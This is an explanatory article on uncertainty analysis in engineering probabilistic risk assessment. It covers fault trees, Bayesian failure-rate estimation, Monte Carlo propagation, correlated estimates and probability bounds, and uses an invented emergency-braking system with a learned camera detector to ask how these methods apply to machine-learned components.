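# Uncertainty analysis in engineering risk assessment, and whether it extends to machine-learned components

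## What does an engineering risk assessment calculate?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a structured way of estimating what can go wrong in an engineered system, how likely it is and how bad the result would be. Engineers use it for nuclear reactors, spacecraft and other systems whose worst accidents happen too rarely for their frequency to be estimated from past accidents alone. The analyst breaks the accident into smaller failures that happen often enough to leave records, such as a pump failing to start, gives each one a probability, and calculates the frequency of the accident from those probabilities. Uncertainty analysis tracks how uncertain the probabilities are and how uncertain they make the calculated frequency.

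Engineers developed the method for hardware. Bell Telephone Laboratories first used the fault tree, one of its two main diagrams, in 1962 on the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, according to Rausand (2005), and the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large application. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports that an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that the agency turned away from numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

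Newer systems also contain machine-learned components, such as a camera system that detects pedestrians. The behaviour of such a component comes from its training data, whereas a pump's comes from its design and manufacture. It is not obvious that the old arithmetic still works when one of its inputs describes a machine-learned component.

### The three questions

The standard definition of risk in this field comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions:

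1. What can go wrong?
2. How likely is it?
3. What are the consequences if it does?

An engineering risk assessment produces a table. Each row holds a scenario s, its probability p and the damage x it would cause, and the risk is the whole set of rows, R = {(s, p, x)}. Many people use a shorter definition. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* defines it as the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences, which yields a single figure such as euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading, because a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can have the same product. A one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of one death both give 0.001 deaths. They preferred to sort the rows by damage, add up the probabilities starting from the worst row, and plot the chance of each level of damage or worse.

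One obvious objection is that nobody can list every scenario. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrased a critic who worried only about the scenarios that a study's analysts had not thought of. They granted the point and added a row called "other" to hold every scenario missing from the list. They proposed estimating its frequency with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence, using the fact that no such scenario has yet occurred. This is better than ignoring the problem, but it has two limits. A record with no such scenarios can rule out frequent ones, but it provides little information about rare ones, which are the reason for doing the analysis. Also, nobody can fill in the damage column for an accident that has not been described.

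### Event trees, fault trees and cut sets

Two diagrams produce the rows and their probabilities.

An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe or a loss of power, and follows it forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. Every path through the branches is one scenario. Garrick, in *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Perspective of QMU*, sets out how to calculate its frequency. For an initiating event I and two safeguards A and B that both fail, the frequency of the path is

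frequency of I × (fraction of times A fails, given I) × (fraction of times B fails, given I and the failure of A).

Because of the word "given" in that formula, the last fraction covers only the occasions when the first safeguard has already failed, and those may be unusual.

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with one particular system failure, the top event, and traces its immediate causes, then their causes, until each branch ends in basic events, the smallest failures that are given their own probabilities. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough to produce the failure above, and an AND gate joins them when all of them must occur. The analyst chooses how far to break failures down, so a pump failure can be one basic event or can be traced further to failures of motors and seals. The tree covers only its own top event and includes only the contributing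 failures that the analyst found credible.

In a large tree, the same basic event may appear on several branches, which makes it hard to see which failures would make the system fail. Engineers therefore use the algebra of AND and OR to reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any event were removed. Suppose that water reaches a tank through one valve, and that either of two pumps can drive it. The flow stops if the valve sticks shut or if both pumps fail, so the minimal cut sets are {valve} and {pump 1, pump 2}. The combination {valve, pump 1} also stops the flow, but it is not minimal because the valve alone is enough. Two analysts may draw different trees for this system, but if the trees are logically equivalent, they have the same minimal cut sets.

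If the events in a cut set are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of another, the probability of the set is the product of their probabilities. The probability of the top event is roughly the sum of the cut sets' probabilities. This sum is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which two cut sets occur together, but the error is negligible when the probabilities are small.

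### A worked example: emergency braking

Consider a vehicle that brakes by itself when something is in its way. The system is invented, and so are all its numbers.

| Event | Invented value |
|---|---|
| An obstacle demands emergency braking | 0.01 per hour |
| The learned camera detector misses the obstacle | 0.001 per demand |
| The radar misses the obstacle | 0.01 per demand |
| The brakes fail | 0.00001 per demand |

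The initiating event is the obstacle. The top event of the fault tree is "the vehicle does not brake for it", which has an OR gate below it with two inputs, "neither sensor detects the obstacle" and "the brakes fail". The brake failure is a basic event, so the tree does not break it down further. Either sensor can trigger the brakes alone, so "neither sensor detects the obstacle" has an AND gate below it, with "the camera misses" and "the radar misses" as its inputs.

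That gives two minimal cut sets:

- {camera misses, radar misses}, with probability 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001
- {brakes fail}, with probability 0.00001

Together they come to 0.00002 per demand. With 0.01 demands an hour, the system fails about 0.0000002 times an hour, or once in five million hours of driving. The double counting inflates the result by about one part in 200,000.

Half of the total comes from the sensors. If the camera's true miss probability were 0.01 instead of 0.001, the system would fail 11 times in 10 million hours, five and a half times as often. The multiplication inside the first cut set matters even more. It is valid only if the radar is no worse than usual on the obstacles that the camera misses. If the radar missed all of those obstacles, the sensors would fail together on 0.001 of demands, and the system's failure rate would rise to about 1 in 100,000 hours. That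 is fifty times the original figure and the same rate as for a vehicle with no radar.

So far the calculation answers only the first two of Kaplan and Garrick's questions, and leaves out the third, which asks about consequences. A failure to brake at walking pace has different consequences from one on a motorway, so a full assessment would split the top event by speed and put the two failures in different rows of the table.

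### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a movable line between them

Engineers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is variation that is modeled as random. For example, if a camera misses one obstacle in a thousand, we don't know which one it will miss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The camera's miss rate may be one in five hundred instead, and we have not tested enough to know.

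Kaplan and Garrick made much the same distinction in different terms. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, even imagined ones, and "probability" for a degree of belief. A person can give the chance of heads on the next coin toss as one number, but needs a curve to show how believable each possible fraction of heads is over the next 10,000 tosses. In the braking example, 0.001 is a frequency. An engineer can represent what they know about it as a curve over the possible frequencies, which narrows as evidence comes in.

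In practice, aleatory and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate, because the random part of a model is itself an estimate. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li gives the example of wind loads on a building, where the wind is aleatory but its long-term statistics come from a limited historical record. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) state the usual working rule in *Aleatory or epistemic*: uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not.

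The division between random and epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on the model. In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel reviewing methods for estimating earthquake hazard described two models of the same region. One treats earthquakes as random events spread evenly over an area. The other represents individual faults, with uncertain positions and stresses. The panel expected the total uncertainty and mean hazard to be about the same in both models, but far more of the uncertainty to be classed as epistemic in the second. So a percentile of the hazard depends partly on how the analyst divides the uncertainty, while the mean does not. Similarly, an engineer can treat the camera's misses as random at one in a thousand, or can find that most of them happen in low sun, in which case much of the apparent randomness is explained by the sun's position.

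Whether uncertainty is labelled aleatory or epistemic should not affect a single bet. The panel illustrates this with a coin toss. The uncertainty is aleatory before the toss and epistemic once the coin has landed under someone's hand, but a rational person would accept the same odds at either moment. The label matters more for deciding what to do next, because testing reduces only the epistemic part.

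Machine-learning researchers also use both words, usually with the spelling "aleatoric", but do not agree on what they mean. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, argues that the common understanding wrongly links separate things, including a model's subjective uncertainty and objective measures of how well it predicts. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes several conflicting definitions, one of which equates epistemic uncertainty with the density of the training data. A figure labelled "epistemic" in a neural network's output may therefore not be what a reactor analyst means by the word.

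### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides epistemic uncertainty into three types in NUREG-1855, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017).

**Parameter uncertainty** is doubt about the numbers. Most basic events are rare, so there is little data on them, and what there is can be ambiguous. For example, a maintenance record may not show whether a defect would have stopped the component from working. Analysts express this doubt as a probability distribution over each number. For the braking system, they might be unsure whether the camera's figure is 0.001 or 0.002.

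**Model uncertainty** is doubt about the form of the model, where several approaches are available and none is clearly more correct. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a system that may need one pump or two to succeed in a given accident, which changes the logic of the tree. They also name digital instrumentation and controls, whose failure modes engineers do not know or only partly understand. Analysts usually pick one assumption and check whether a different one would change the result. In the braking system, model uncertainty includes doubt about whether the camera and the radar miss obstacles independently, and whether the camera has a fixed miss probability at all.

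**Completeness uncertainty** concerns what the model leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate, as when a plant's assessment does not cover earthquakes, and a separate pessimistic calculation can often show whether they matter. Others are unknown, so their effect cannot be calculated. The NRC relies on defence in depth (several layers of protection), safety margins and monitoring of the plant in operation to guard against these. The braking tree also deliberately omits the possibility that the camera may report an obstacle that is not there, and the vehicle may then brake hard in front of a lorry. The figure of 2 in 10 million does not include this because it is a different top event.

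The boundaries between these types of uncertainty are not sharp. Drouin and colleagues concede that changing a parameter can amount to a subtle change in the form of the model. They keep the types separate because analysts have mature methods for parameter uncertainty and much less formal ones for the other two.

### What makes a component "learned"

A learned component is a part of a system whose input-output behaviour is fitted to data instead of specified by a designer. To make the camera detector, engineers collect many images in which people have marked the obstacles. They choose a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the outputs match the marks on most of the images.

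A pump differs in almost every respect. Its designer knows what flow it should deliver and why each part is shaped as it is. It fails because seals wear and bearings seize, and a hundred pumps of the same make will fail at different times, so their operators can count the failures.

Like hand-written code, the camera detector does not wear out, and every vehicle with the same software version has the same detector with the same blind spots. But when hand-written code goes wrong, someone can usually trace the fault to particular lines and compare them with what the program was supposed to do. Nobody wrote a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so when the detector misses one, there is no faulty line to find. The only full statement of what it should have done is a collection of examples, which may contain nothing similar to the case it missed.

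The fault tree doesn't represent any of this. It uses one probability for each basic event, and the camera's is multiplied in the same way as the brakes'. An engineer could get the camera's 0.001 by running the detector on 100,000 marked obstacles and counting 100 misses. What must be true of that number for the calculation to be meaningful?

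## How is uncertainty about components carried through to the system?

The camera's 100 misses in 100,000 marked obstacles give an estimate of its miss rate and show how far off that estimate could plausibly be. A risk assessment needs both. Analysts first describe what they know about each component's failure rate with a probability distribution, which is Kaplan and Garrick's curve over the possible frequencies. They then calculate what those distributions imply about the system's failure rate.

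### Estimating one component

Classical statistics describes uncertainty about a rate with a confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true value in, for example, 95% of repeated experiments. The interval gives no probabilities for the values inside it, so there is no simple rule for multiplying a camera's interval by a radar's. Bayesian statistics gives the unknown rate a probability distribution, which analysts can combine with the distributions for other rates. Bohn, Wheeler and Parry (1988) reviewed both approaches for the NRC in *Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* and found that they produce compatible numbers when there is enough data, but that Bayesian results are easier to carry through a model.

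A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior distribution, which represents what the analyst believed about a component's failure rate before seeing the component's own records. Using Bayes' theorem, the analyst multiplies the prior by the probability of those records under each possible failure rate, then rescales the result so that the total probability is one. This gives the posterior distribution.

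Some components, such as a standby pump, have to work when something calls on them. If every demand has the same failure probability p, and one demand does not affect the next, the chance of x failures in n demands is proportional to p^x (1 − p)^(n − x). The usual prior is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) (1 − p)^(b − 1). The product of the two has the same form as the prior, so the update only changes the two parameters:

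beta(a, b) becomes beta(a + x, b + n − x), with mean (a + x) / (a + b + n)

The prior therefore acts like an earlier test of a + b demands, of which a failed.

NRC training slides use a beta(0.957, 190) prior for failure to start, which has a mean of 0.957/190.957, or about 0.0050. Suppose a plant then records 2 failures in 100 attempts, a failure rate of 0.02. The posterior is beta(2.957, 288), with a mean of 0.0102. This is closer to the prior mean than to the plant's rate because the prior counts as about 191 attempts and the record as 100. Relative to the mean, the standard deviation falls from 102% to 58%.

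Other failures happen during continuous operation, and for these the quantity of interest is a rate λ per unit of time. If the rate is constant, the usual prior is a gamma distribution, and x failures in an operating time t change it as follows:

gamma(a, b) becomes gamma(a + x, b + t), with mean (a + x) / (b + t)

The same slides use gamma(1.58, 43.96 reactor-critical years) for the loss of off-site power, where a reactor-critical year is a year with the reactor running. The mean is 0.036 a year, or once in 28 years. If a plant then runs for ten years without losing power, the mean falls to 1.58/53.96, or 0.029 a year. Dividing that plant's failures by its running time would give an implausible rate of zero.

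The choice of prior depends on how much data there is. Bohn and colleagues proposed three methods for the assessment of the LaSalle nuclear plant. Analysts could use a prior that adds almost no information where the plant had enough records of its own. They would update an estimate based on other plants where it had only a few records, and ask experts where data were limited or missing. Drouin and colleagues expect wider uncertainty for new reactor designs, because they have no operating history and data from older plants or other industries may not apply.

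Ignorance is hard to express as a prior. Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*, considers a system that works only if both of its components work. In ten tests the system fails once, because of the first component. An analyst who knows nothing beforehand might give every failure probability between 0 and 1 equal weight. If the analyst applies that prior to each component, updates both with the test results and combines them, the mean system failure probability is 0.24. If the analyst instead applies the prior to the whole system and updates once, the mean is 0.17.

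Both calculations use the same evidence, but their priors are not equivalent. Two components that each have an average failure probability of one half make a system that fails three quarters of the time, so an analyst who claims ignorance about the components is implicitly pessimistic about the system. When Guarro derived the system's prior from the component priors, the two answers were almost the same. He notes that this matters for rockets, where engineers know more about the whole than about the parts. A failure probability between 0.01 and 0.10 per mission is easy to defend for an established launch vehicle, but no comparable range exists for one of its check valves.

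### The lognormal distribution and its error factor

Analysts often express uncertainty about a failure rate as a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows the normal bell curve. It suits quantities that are known only to within some factor, and it never produces a negative rate. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, then

error factor = 95th percentile / median = exp(1.645σ)

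mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

Ninety per cent of the probability lies between the median divided by the error factor and the median multiplied by it, so an error factor of 10 spans a hundredfold range. In that case σ is 1.40, and the mean is 2.7 times the median because a small chance of a very high rate pulls the mean up.

For the camera, 100 misses in 100,000 obstacles give a distribution with an error factor of only about 1.2. With this much test data, almost any prior would lead to the same result. But the narrow distribution accounts only for the limited number of test images. An engineer who doubts that those images resemble the road might choose an error factor of 10 instead, though this is a judgement, and nothing in the counts supports 10 over 5 or 20. Some analysts prefer not to choose a shape for the distribution and use a probability box, which only sets bounds on it.

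The braking example uses the wide distribution for the camera. All the values are again invented, and the means are the same as before.

| Failure per demand | Mean | Error factor | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses (C) | 0.001 | 10 | 0.00038 | 0.000038 to 0.0038 |
| Radar misses (R) | 0.01 | 3 | 0.0080 | 0.0027 to 0.024 |
| Brakes fail (B) | 0.00001 | 3 | 0.0000080 | 0.0000027 to 0.000024 |

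The two minimal cut sets give the probability that the vehicle fails to brake as P = C × R + B. We need to find the distribution of P.

### The linear formula

The simplest method comes from the science of measurement. The standard reference is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), usually known as the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement or GUM. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes it for laboratories that calculate one quantity from several measured ones. For a result y = f(x₁, x₂, …), the formula is

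u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here u(xᵢ) is the standard deviation that expresses the uncertainty of input i. The sensitivity cᵢ is the partial derivative of f with respect to xᵢ, which measures how much y changes when that input changes slightly. The second sum runs over every pair of inputs and contains their covariance u(xᵢ, xⱼ), which is positive if the two estimates tend to err in the same direction and zero if their errors are unrelated.

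In the braking system, the sensitivity to the camera is R, or 0.01, because a camera miss matters only when the radar misses too. The sensitivity to the radar is C, or 0.001, and the sensitivity to the brakes is 1. Multiplying each by the standard deviation of its input gives 0.0000247 for the camera and 0.0000075 each for the radar and the brakes. The three estimates come from separate data, so the covariances are zero, and the standard deviation of the result is the square root of the summed squares, 0.000027. The camera accounts for 84% of the variance, so an engineer who wants a more certain result should first reduce the uncertainty about the camera.

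The formula replaces f with a straight line through the best estimates. This is valid if f is nearly straight over the whole plausible range of the inputs. De Vasconcelos, Soares and colleagues point out in *Treatment of Uncertainties in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that if the inputs have large variances, an accurate answer needs further terms of the Taylor series. These terms become complicated in a large model.

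The linear formula underestimates the variance of a product of two independent inputs. Let v₁ and v₂ be the inputs' relative variances, meaning each input's variance divided by the square of its mean. The relative variance of the product is exactly v₁ + v₂ + v₁v₂, but the linear formula omits v₁v₂. When both error factors are 1.2, v₁ and v₂ are about 0.012, so the omitted term is negligible. For the camera and the radar, they are 6.1 and 0.56, so the omitted term is 3.4. The true standard deviation of P is 0.000033, but the linear formula gives 0.000027.

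The linear method also gives only a mean and a standard deviation. For the braking system these are 0.00002 and 0.000027, and a bell curve with those values would put a good part of its probability below zero. The method works well for uncertainties of a few per cent or less, which are common in laboratory measurements, but failure rates uncertain by a factor of 10 need a method that keeps the whole distribution.

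### Monte Carlo and Latin hypercube sampling

Monte Carlo simulation, which JCGM covers in a supplement to the GUM, does not require the model f to be linear. The computer draws one value at random from each input distribution, puts the values into the model and records the result. It repeats this thousands of times, and the recorded results form the distribution of the output.

With enough draws, the mean of the braking system's failure probability settles at 0.00002 per demand and the median at about 0.000013. Ninety per cent of the results lie between about 0.0000045 and 0.000052. At 0.01 demands an hour, that range runs from one failure in 22 million hours to one in 1.9 million. The mean is one failure in five million hours, the same as in the first calculation, but the top of the range is more than ten times the bottom.

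The mean lies at about the 71st percentile of this distribution. Drouin and colleagues cite a 1997 NRC paper which found that the means in typical assessments fall between the 70th and 80th percentiles. The NRC compares means with most of its numerical limits, so a small chance of a very high failure rate counts against a plant even when the median is well within the limit.

The results of a simulation vary from run to run. The standard error of the mean is σ/√n, where σ is here the standard deviation of the results and n is the number of draws. With 10,000 draws, the braking system's mean has a standard error of 1.6%, and halving it would take four times as many draws. Drouin and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with more draws until the error is small enough or stops changing much.

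Latin hypercube sampling reaches a stable answer with fewer draws than ordinary Monte Carlo. For a run of 100 draws, the computer divides each input distribution into 100 slices of equal probability and takes one value from each slice. It then combines the values of the different inputs at random. Every run therefore includes a value from the worst 1% of the camera's distribution, whereas 100 ordinary Monte Carlo draws would miss that slice 37% of the time. Bohn and colleagues recommended the method for LaSalle, and Drouin and colleagues also recommend it but do not require it.

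Sampling is fast for a fault tree, but it can be slow if each draw needs a long physical simulation. For those cases, de Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the Wilks method, which gives a cautious upper bound from few runs without assuming the shape of the distribution. For example, the largest of 59 random results has a 95% chance of lying above the 95th percentile, because the chance that all 59 fall below that percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

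### Keeping ignorance and chance apart

The simulation above covered only the epistemic uncertainty about the three failure rates. A two-loop simulation adds the aleatory uncertainty and keeps the two kinds separate. The outer loop draws one possible set of failure rates. The inner loop treats those rates as true and simulates many histories of operation, in which failures occur at random. The outer loop then draws another set, and the inner loop runs again.

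Suppose a fleet drives five million hours and meets 50,000 emergency demands. If the true probability of braking failure per demand is at the 5th percentile, 0.0000045, the expected number of failures is 0.23 and the chance of having none is 80%. At the 95th percentile, the expected number is 2.6 and the chance of having none is 7%, a difference that comes from epistemic uncertainty about the failure probability.

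A single loop that draws new rates for each history would give one figure, about 48%. It is a reasonable basis for a bet on whether the fleet will have a failure, but it does not show whether further testing could change the odds. In a model as simple as this one, a formula for the chance of zero failures can replace the inner loop. Without a formula, 1,000 outer draws with 1,000 histories each require a million runs.

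### When two estimates rest on the same data

The braking calculation drew the camera's and the radar's failure rates separately because they came from separate tests. Many systems contain several components of the same type, such as pumps, and analysts estimate their failure rates from one set of records. If that estimate is too low for one pump, it is too low for all of them. This dependence is called the state-of-knowledge correlation, which Apostolakis and Kaplan described in 1981.

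Suppose a system fails only if two identical valves both fail, and an engineer considers 0.001 and 0.019 equally believable values for a valve's failure probability. Whichever value is true applies to both valves, so the pair's failure probability is either 0.000001 or 0.000361, and the average of those is 0.000181. Squaring the mean for a single valve, 0.01, gives 0.0001, only a little more than half the right answer.

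The valves in this example still fail independently of each other, and only the estimates of their failure rates are dependent. If the engineer knew the true rate, multiplying it by itself would be correct.

For a lognormal estimate X with median m, the size of the effect follows from the formulas for its averages:

- the mean of X is m exp(σ²/2), so the square of the mean is m² exp(σ²)
- the mean of X² is m² exp(2σ²)

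When two identical components share the same uncertain failure probability, and that probability has a lognormal distribution, the mean of its square is exp(σ²) times the square of its mean, where σ is the standard deviation of its logarithm. At an error factor of 10, σ² is 1.96 and the ratio is 7.1, so an analyst who multiplies the two components' means underestimates the probability that both fail by a factor of about seven. For three identical components, the ratio is exp(3σ²), or about 360.

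The linear formula does not capture this, even with its covariance terms, which widen the distribution of the result but do not change its mean. The mean of a product of two correlated quantities is the product of their means plus their covariance, and a linear approximation omits the covariance from the mean.

Drouin and colleagues illustrate the problem with two motor-operated valves in parallel, using data from Apostolakis and Kaplan. The system fails if both valves fail to open. The mean failure probability of one valve is 0.0015, and the mean of its square is 0.000006.

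| Two valves in parallel | Shared estimate | Treated as separate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability that both fail | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 |
| Variance | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 50.6 |

A lognormal distribution with an error factor of about 5 would give the same ratio of means, so the example does not depend on an unusually uncertain valve. The variance ratio makes the error look larger than it is because variance is squared; the standard deviation is too small by a factor of about seven.

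The effect on a whole plant is usually much smaller, because only some of the risk comes from cut sets that contain such pairs. The right-hand columns below show how large that share of total risk has to be before the correlation matters, which here means adding about 10% to the result. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, calculated these shares in *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008). The ratios follow from the formulas above.

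| Error factor | Ratio, two components | Ratio, three components | Share for 10%, two components | Share for 10%, three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 18% | 3% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 18 | 8% | 1% |
| 10 | 7.1 | 360 | 2% | much less than 1% |

For pairs, the formula implies similar limits of 18%, 6% and 1.6%. In several plant models that EPRI surveyed, the correlation raised the estimated frequency of core damage (severe damage to the reactor fuel) by less than 10%. One reason is that plants increasingly use separate data for different groups of components, so fewer components share each estimate. However, EPRI notes that the effect can be large for accidents that begin when two valves in a row rupture and reactor coolant escapes into a connected system. An average over the whole plant hides this effect.

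### What the NRC guidance requires

Drouin and colleagues expect analysts to determine whether the correlation matters in the accident sequences that contribute most to the risk. What follows depends on the level of detail. The US standard for nuclear risk assessments, from two engineering societies (ASME and the American Nuclear Society), defines three levels:

- At the lowest, analysts may report one number for the plant with a rough range, unless the correlation turns out to be important, in which case they must meet the middle level.
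- At the middle level, they need a distribution for every significant basic event. If the correlation is important, they must also propagate those distributions by sampling.
- At the highest level, they do this for all events, whether or not the correlation is important.

For accidents that start inside the plant, a basic event counts as significant if the cut sets containing it make up more than 0.5% of the risk, or if the risk would more than double if the event were certain to happen. The camera in the braking example meets both criteria, because it contributes to half of the risk and the system would fail 500 times as often if the camera missed every obstacle.

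To make the correction, the analyst groups the basic events whose rates come from the same data. On each pass of the simulation, the computer draws one value for the group and uses it for every event in it. Drouin and colleagues remark that proving the correlation unimportant can take as much work as including it. A model also needs separate groups for common-cause failure, in which one shared cause disables several components. For example, all pumps of one type across a plant may share an estimate, while a common-cause group might contain only the pumps of one system.

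To save time in large models, the software discards cut sets whose frequency is below some limit, such as one in a billion per year. If it calculates that frequency by multiplying means, it may discard sets that belong in the result. For example, multiplying means might give a pair of valves a frequency of 0.5 in a billion per year, when the correct figure, with a shared estimate and an error factor of 10, would be about 3.5 in a billion. Later sampling cannot recover a discarded cut set.

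The correlation also matters between cut sets. If two pumps that share an estimate appear in different sets, the correlation doesn't change the mean of the sum, but it increases the uncertainty because both contributions are high or low together.

### The assumptions behind the calculation

All of these methods rely on the following five assumptions.

1. The failure events are listed. Sampling varies the probabilities in the tree but never adds a branch. In the braking example, a failure that nobody included has a probability of zero in every one of the 10,000 draws.

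2. Each event has a stable rate. The beta update treats every demand as having the same failure probability, and the gamma update does the same for every hour. More data brings the estimate closer to the true rate only if there is one fixed rate to find.

3. The data come from the conditions of use. The error factor of 1.2 for the camera is correct only if the 100,000 test obstacles are like those that the vehicle will meet. If they are not, a larger test of the same kind would narrow the distribution around the wrong value.

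4. The dependence between events is known. Multiplying the camera's and the radar's miss probabilities requires knowing whether they tend to miss the same obstacles. The analyst also has to know which estimates rest on shared data.

5. Small errors in the inputs have small effects. The linear formula uses this directly. It also holds for the fault tree, which only adds and multiplies probabilities: if the camera's estimate is wrong by 10%, the braking result is wrong by 5%. Engineers make a similar assumption about the hardware when they test a pump at one temperature and use the result for a slightly higher one.

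## What can be calculated when the distributions are poorly known?

An engineer who gives the camera an error factor of 10 assumes both a lognormal distribution and its width, and the test counts support neither assumption. Engineers dealt with poorly characterised errors long before anyone installed a learned component, and their oldest method doesn't use probabilities. *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment* (Aven and Zio, 2010) describes how designers picked the worst accidents they thought credible and built in safety margins against them. They assumed that a plant able to survive those accidents would survive any other credible one. The Reactor Safety Study undermined this assumption by finding that other accidents could contribute more to the risk.

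Later methods do calculate probabilities, but need less information about the distributions. Some replace a distribution with bounds, and others get the missing numbers from experts.

### Probability boxes

A cumulative distribution gives, for each value x, the probability that an unknown quantity is x or less. A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of such curves, an upper and a lower bound. It includes every distribution whose curve lies between them.

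*Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) shows how to derive the bounds from a few facts, such as that the quantity lies between m and M.

- If the range is all we know, the p-box is a rectangle that allows any distribution between m and M.
- If we also know the mean μ, values below the mean have to balance values above it. To find the largest probability p that can lie at or below some x smaller than the mean, put p at x and the rest at M. Then px + (1 − p)M = μ, so p = (M − μ)/(M − x). The mirror-image argument shows that, for an x above the mean, the probability at or below x is at least (x − μ)/(x − m).
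- If we know a percentile, such as the median, both bounds must pass through that point.

Suppose we know only that the camera's miss rate lies between 0 and 0.1 and has a mean of 0.001. The chance that it exceeds 0.005 could then be anywhere from 0 to 20%, compared with 3% for the lognormal distribution in the braking example. The 95th percentile could be anywhere from 0 to 0.02, compared with 0.0038 for the lognormal. One distribution in this p-box has a 99% chance that the camera never misses and a 1% chance that it misses one obstacle in ten.

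Knowing only a few percentiles can leave the mean very uncertain. If we keep the lognormal's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles but no longer assume its shape, the mean can be anywhere from 0.0004 to 0.007. Nearly three quarters of the upper figure comes from the top 5% of the distribution, where values are limited only by the assumed maximum of 0.1. With a maximum of 1, the mean could be as high as 0.05. Ferson and colleagues therefore warn analysts to set the top of the range at the largest possible value, which may be well above the largest observed value.

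Analysts can also put bounds on a Bayesian estimate by updating a family of priors instead of one. If the family contains every beta prior that carries as much weight as one earlier demand, the posterior mean failure probability ranges from 0 to 0.09 after ten demands with no failures. For the camera, which missed 100 of 100,000 obstacles, the same family gives a range of 0.00100 to 0.00101.

To combine two p-boxes, the computer cuts each into slices of equal probability, with each slice covering an interval of values. It then uses interval arithmetic to combine every slice of one p-box with every slice of the other. The table below uses only two slices per sensor, split at the medians from the braking example, and both miss rates are assumed to be at most 0.1. Each cell shows the possible range for the product of the camera's and radar's miss rates.

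| | Radar: 0 to 0.008 | Radar: 0.008 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: 0 to 0.00038 | 0 to 0.000003 | 0 to 0.000038 |
| Camera: 0.00038 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.0008 | 0.000003 to 0.01 |

If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, each cell has a probability of 0.25. Only the bottom right cell allows a product above 0.0008, so the probability of such a product is at most 0.25. With 100 slices per sensor, the table would have 10,000 cells and the bounds would be tighter.

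If the errors may be related, the probabilities of the cells are unknown, but each row and each column must still add up to 0.5. The bottom right cell can have any probability from 0 to 0.5, and the limit rises from 25% to 50%. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) solves the general problem with linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values of a sum under constraints like these.

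### Unknown dependence between failures

The table concerns errors in the two estimates. A product of miss rates also assumes that the misses themselves are independent, and this assumption has a much larger effect on the braking system. The Fréchet bounds do without it. If A has probability p and B has probability q, then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q)

The upper bound holds because two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower bound holds because P(A or B) equals p + q − P(A and B), and no probability can exceed 1. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (2004), Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues credit Fréchet with proving in 1935 that these are the tightest bounds possible without information about dependence.

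The camera has a miss probability of 0.001 and the radar 0.01, so the probability that both miss lies between 0 and 0.001. Adding the brakes gives a system failure probability between 0.00001 and 0.00101 per demand. At 0.01 demands an hour, the failure rate is between about 1 in 10 million and about 1 in 100,000 an hour. The original answer of 2 in 10 million is near the bottom of this range.

Partial knowledge narrows the bounds. An engineer may be confident that the sensors' misses are not negatively dependent, for example because small or half-hidden obstacles are hard for both sensors to detect. Then the probability that both miss is at least pq, which raises the lower bound to the original 2 in 10 million. The upper bound doesn't change, and lowering it requires evidence of how often the two sensors miss the same obstacles. For learned components, such evidence is a separate topic.

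A correlation coefficient is a poor guide to how serious the dependence is. Ferson and colleagues discuss a formula that gives the probability of a joint failure when the two failures have correlation r:

P(A and B) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

For the two sensors, a correlation of only 0.01 makes a joint miss four times as likely as it would be if the misses were independent. The largest possible correlation is about 0.31, because one sensor is ten times as likely to miss as the other, and at that value the radar misses everything that the camera misses. A correlation of 0.3, which an analyst might call moderate, is therefore almost the worst case.

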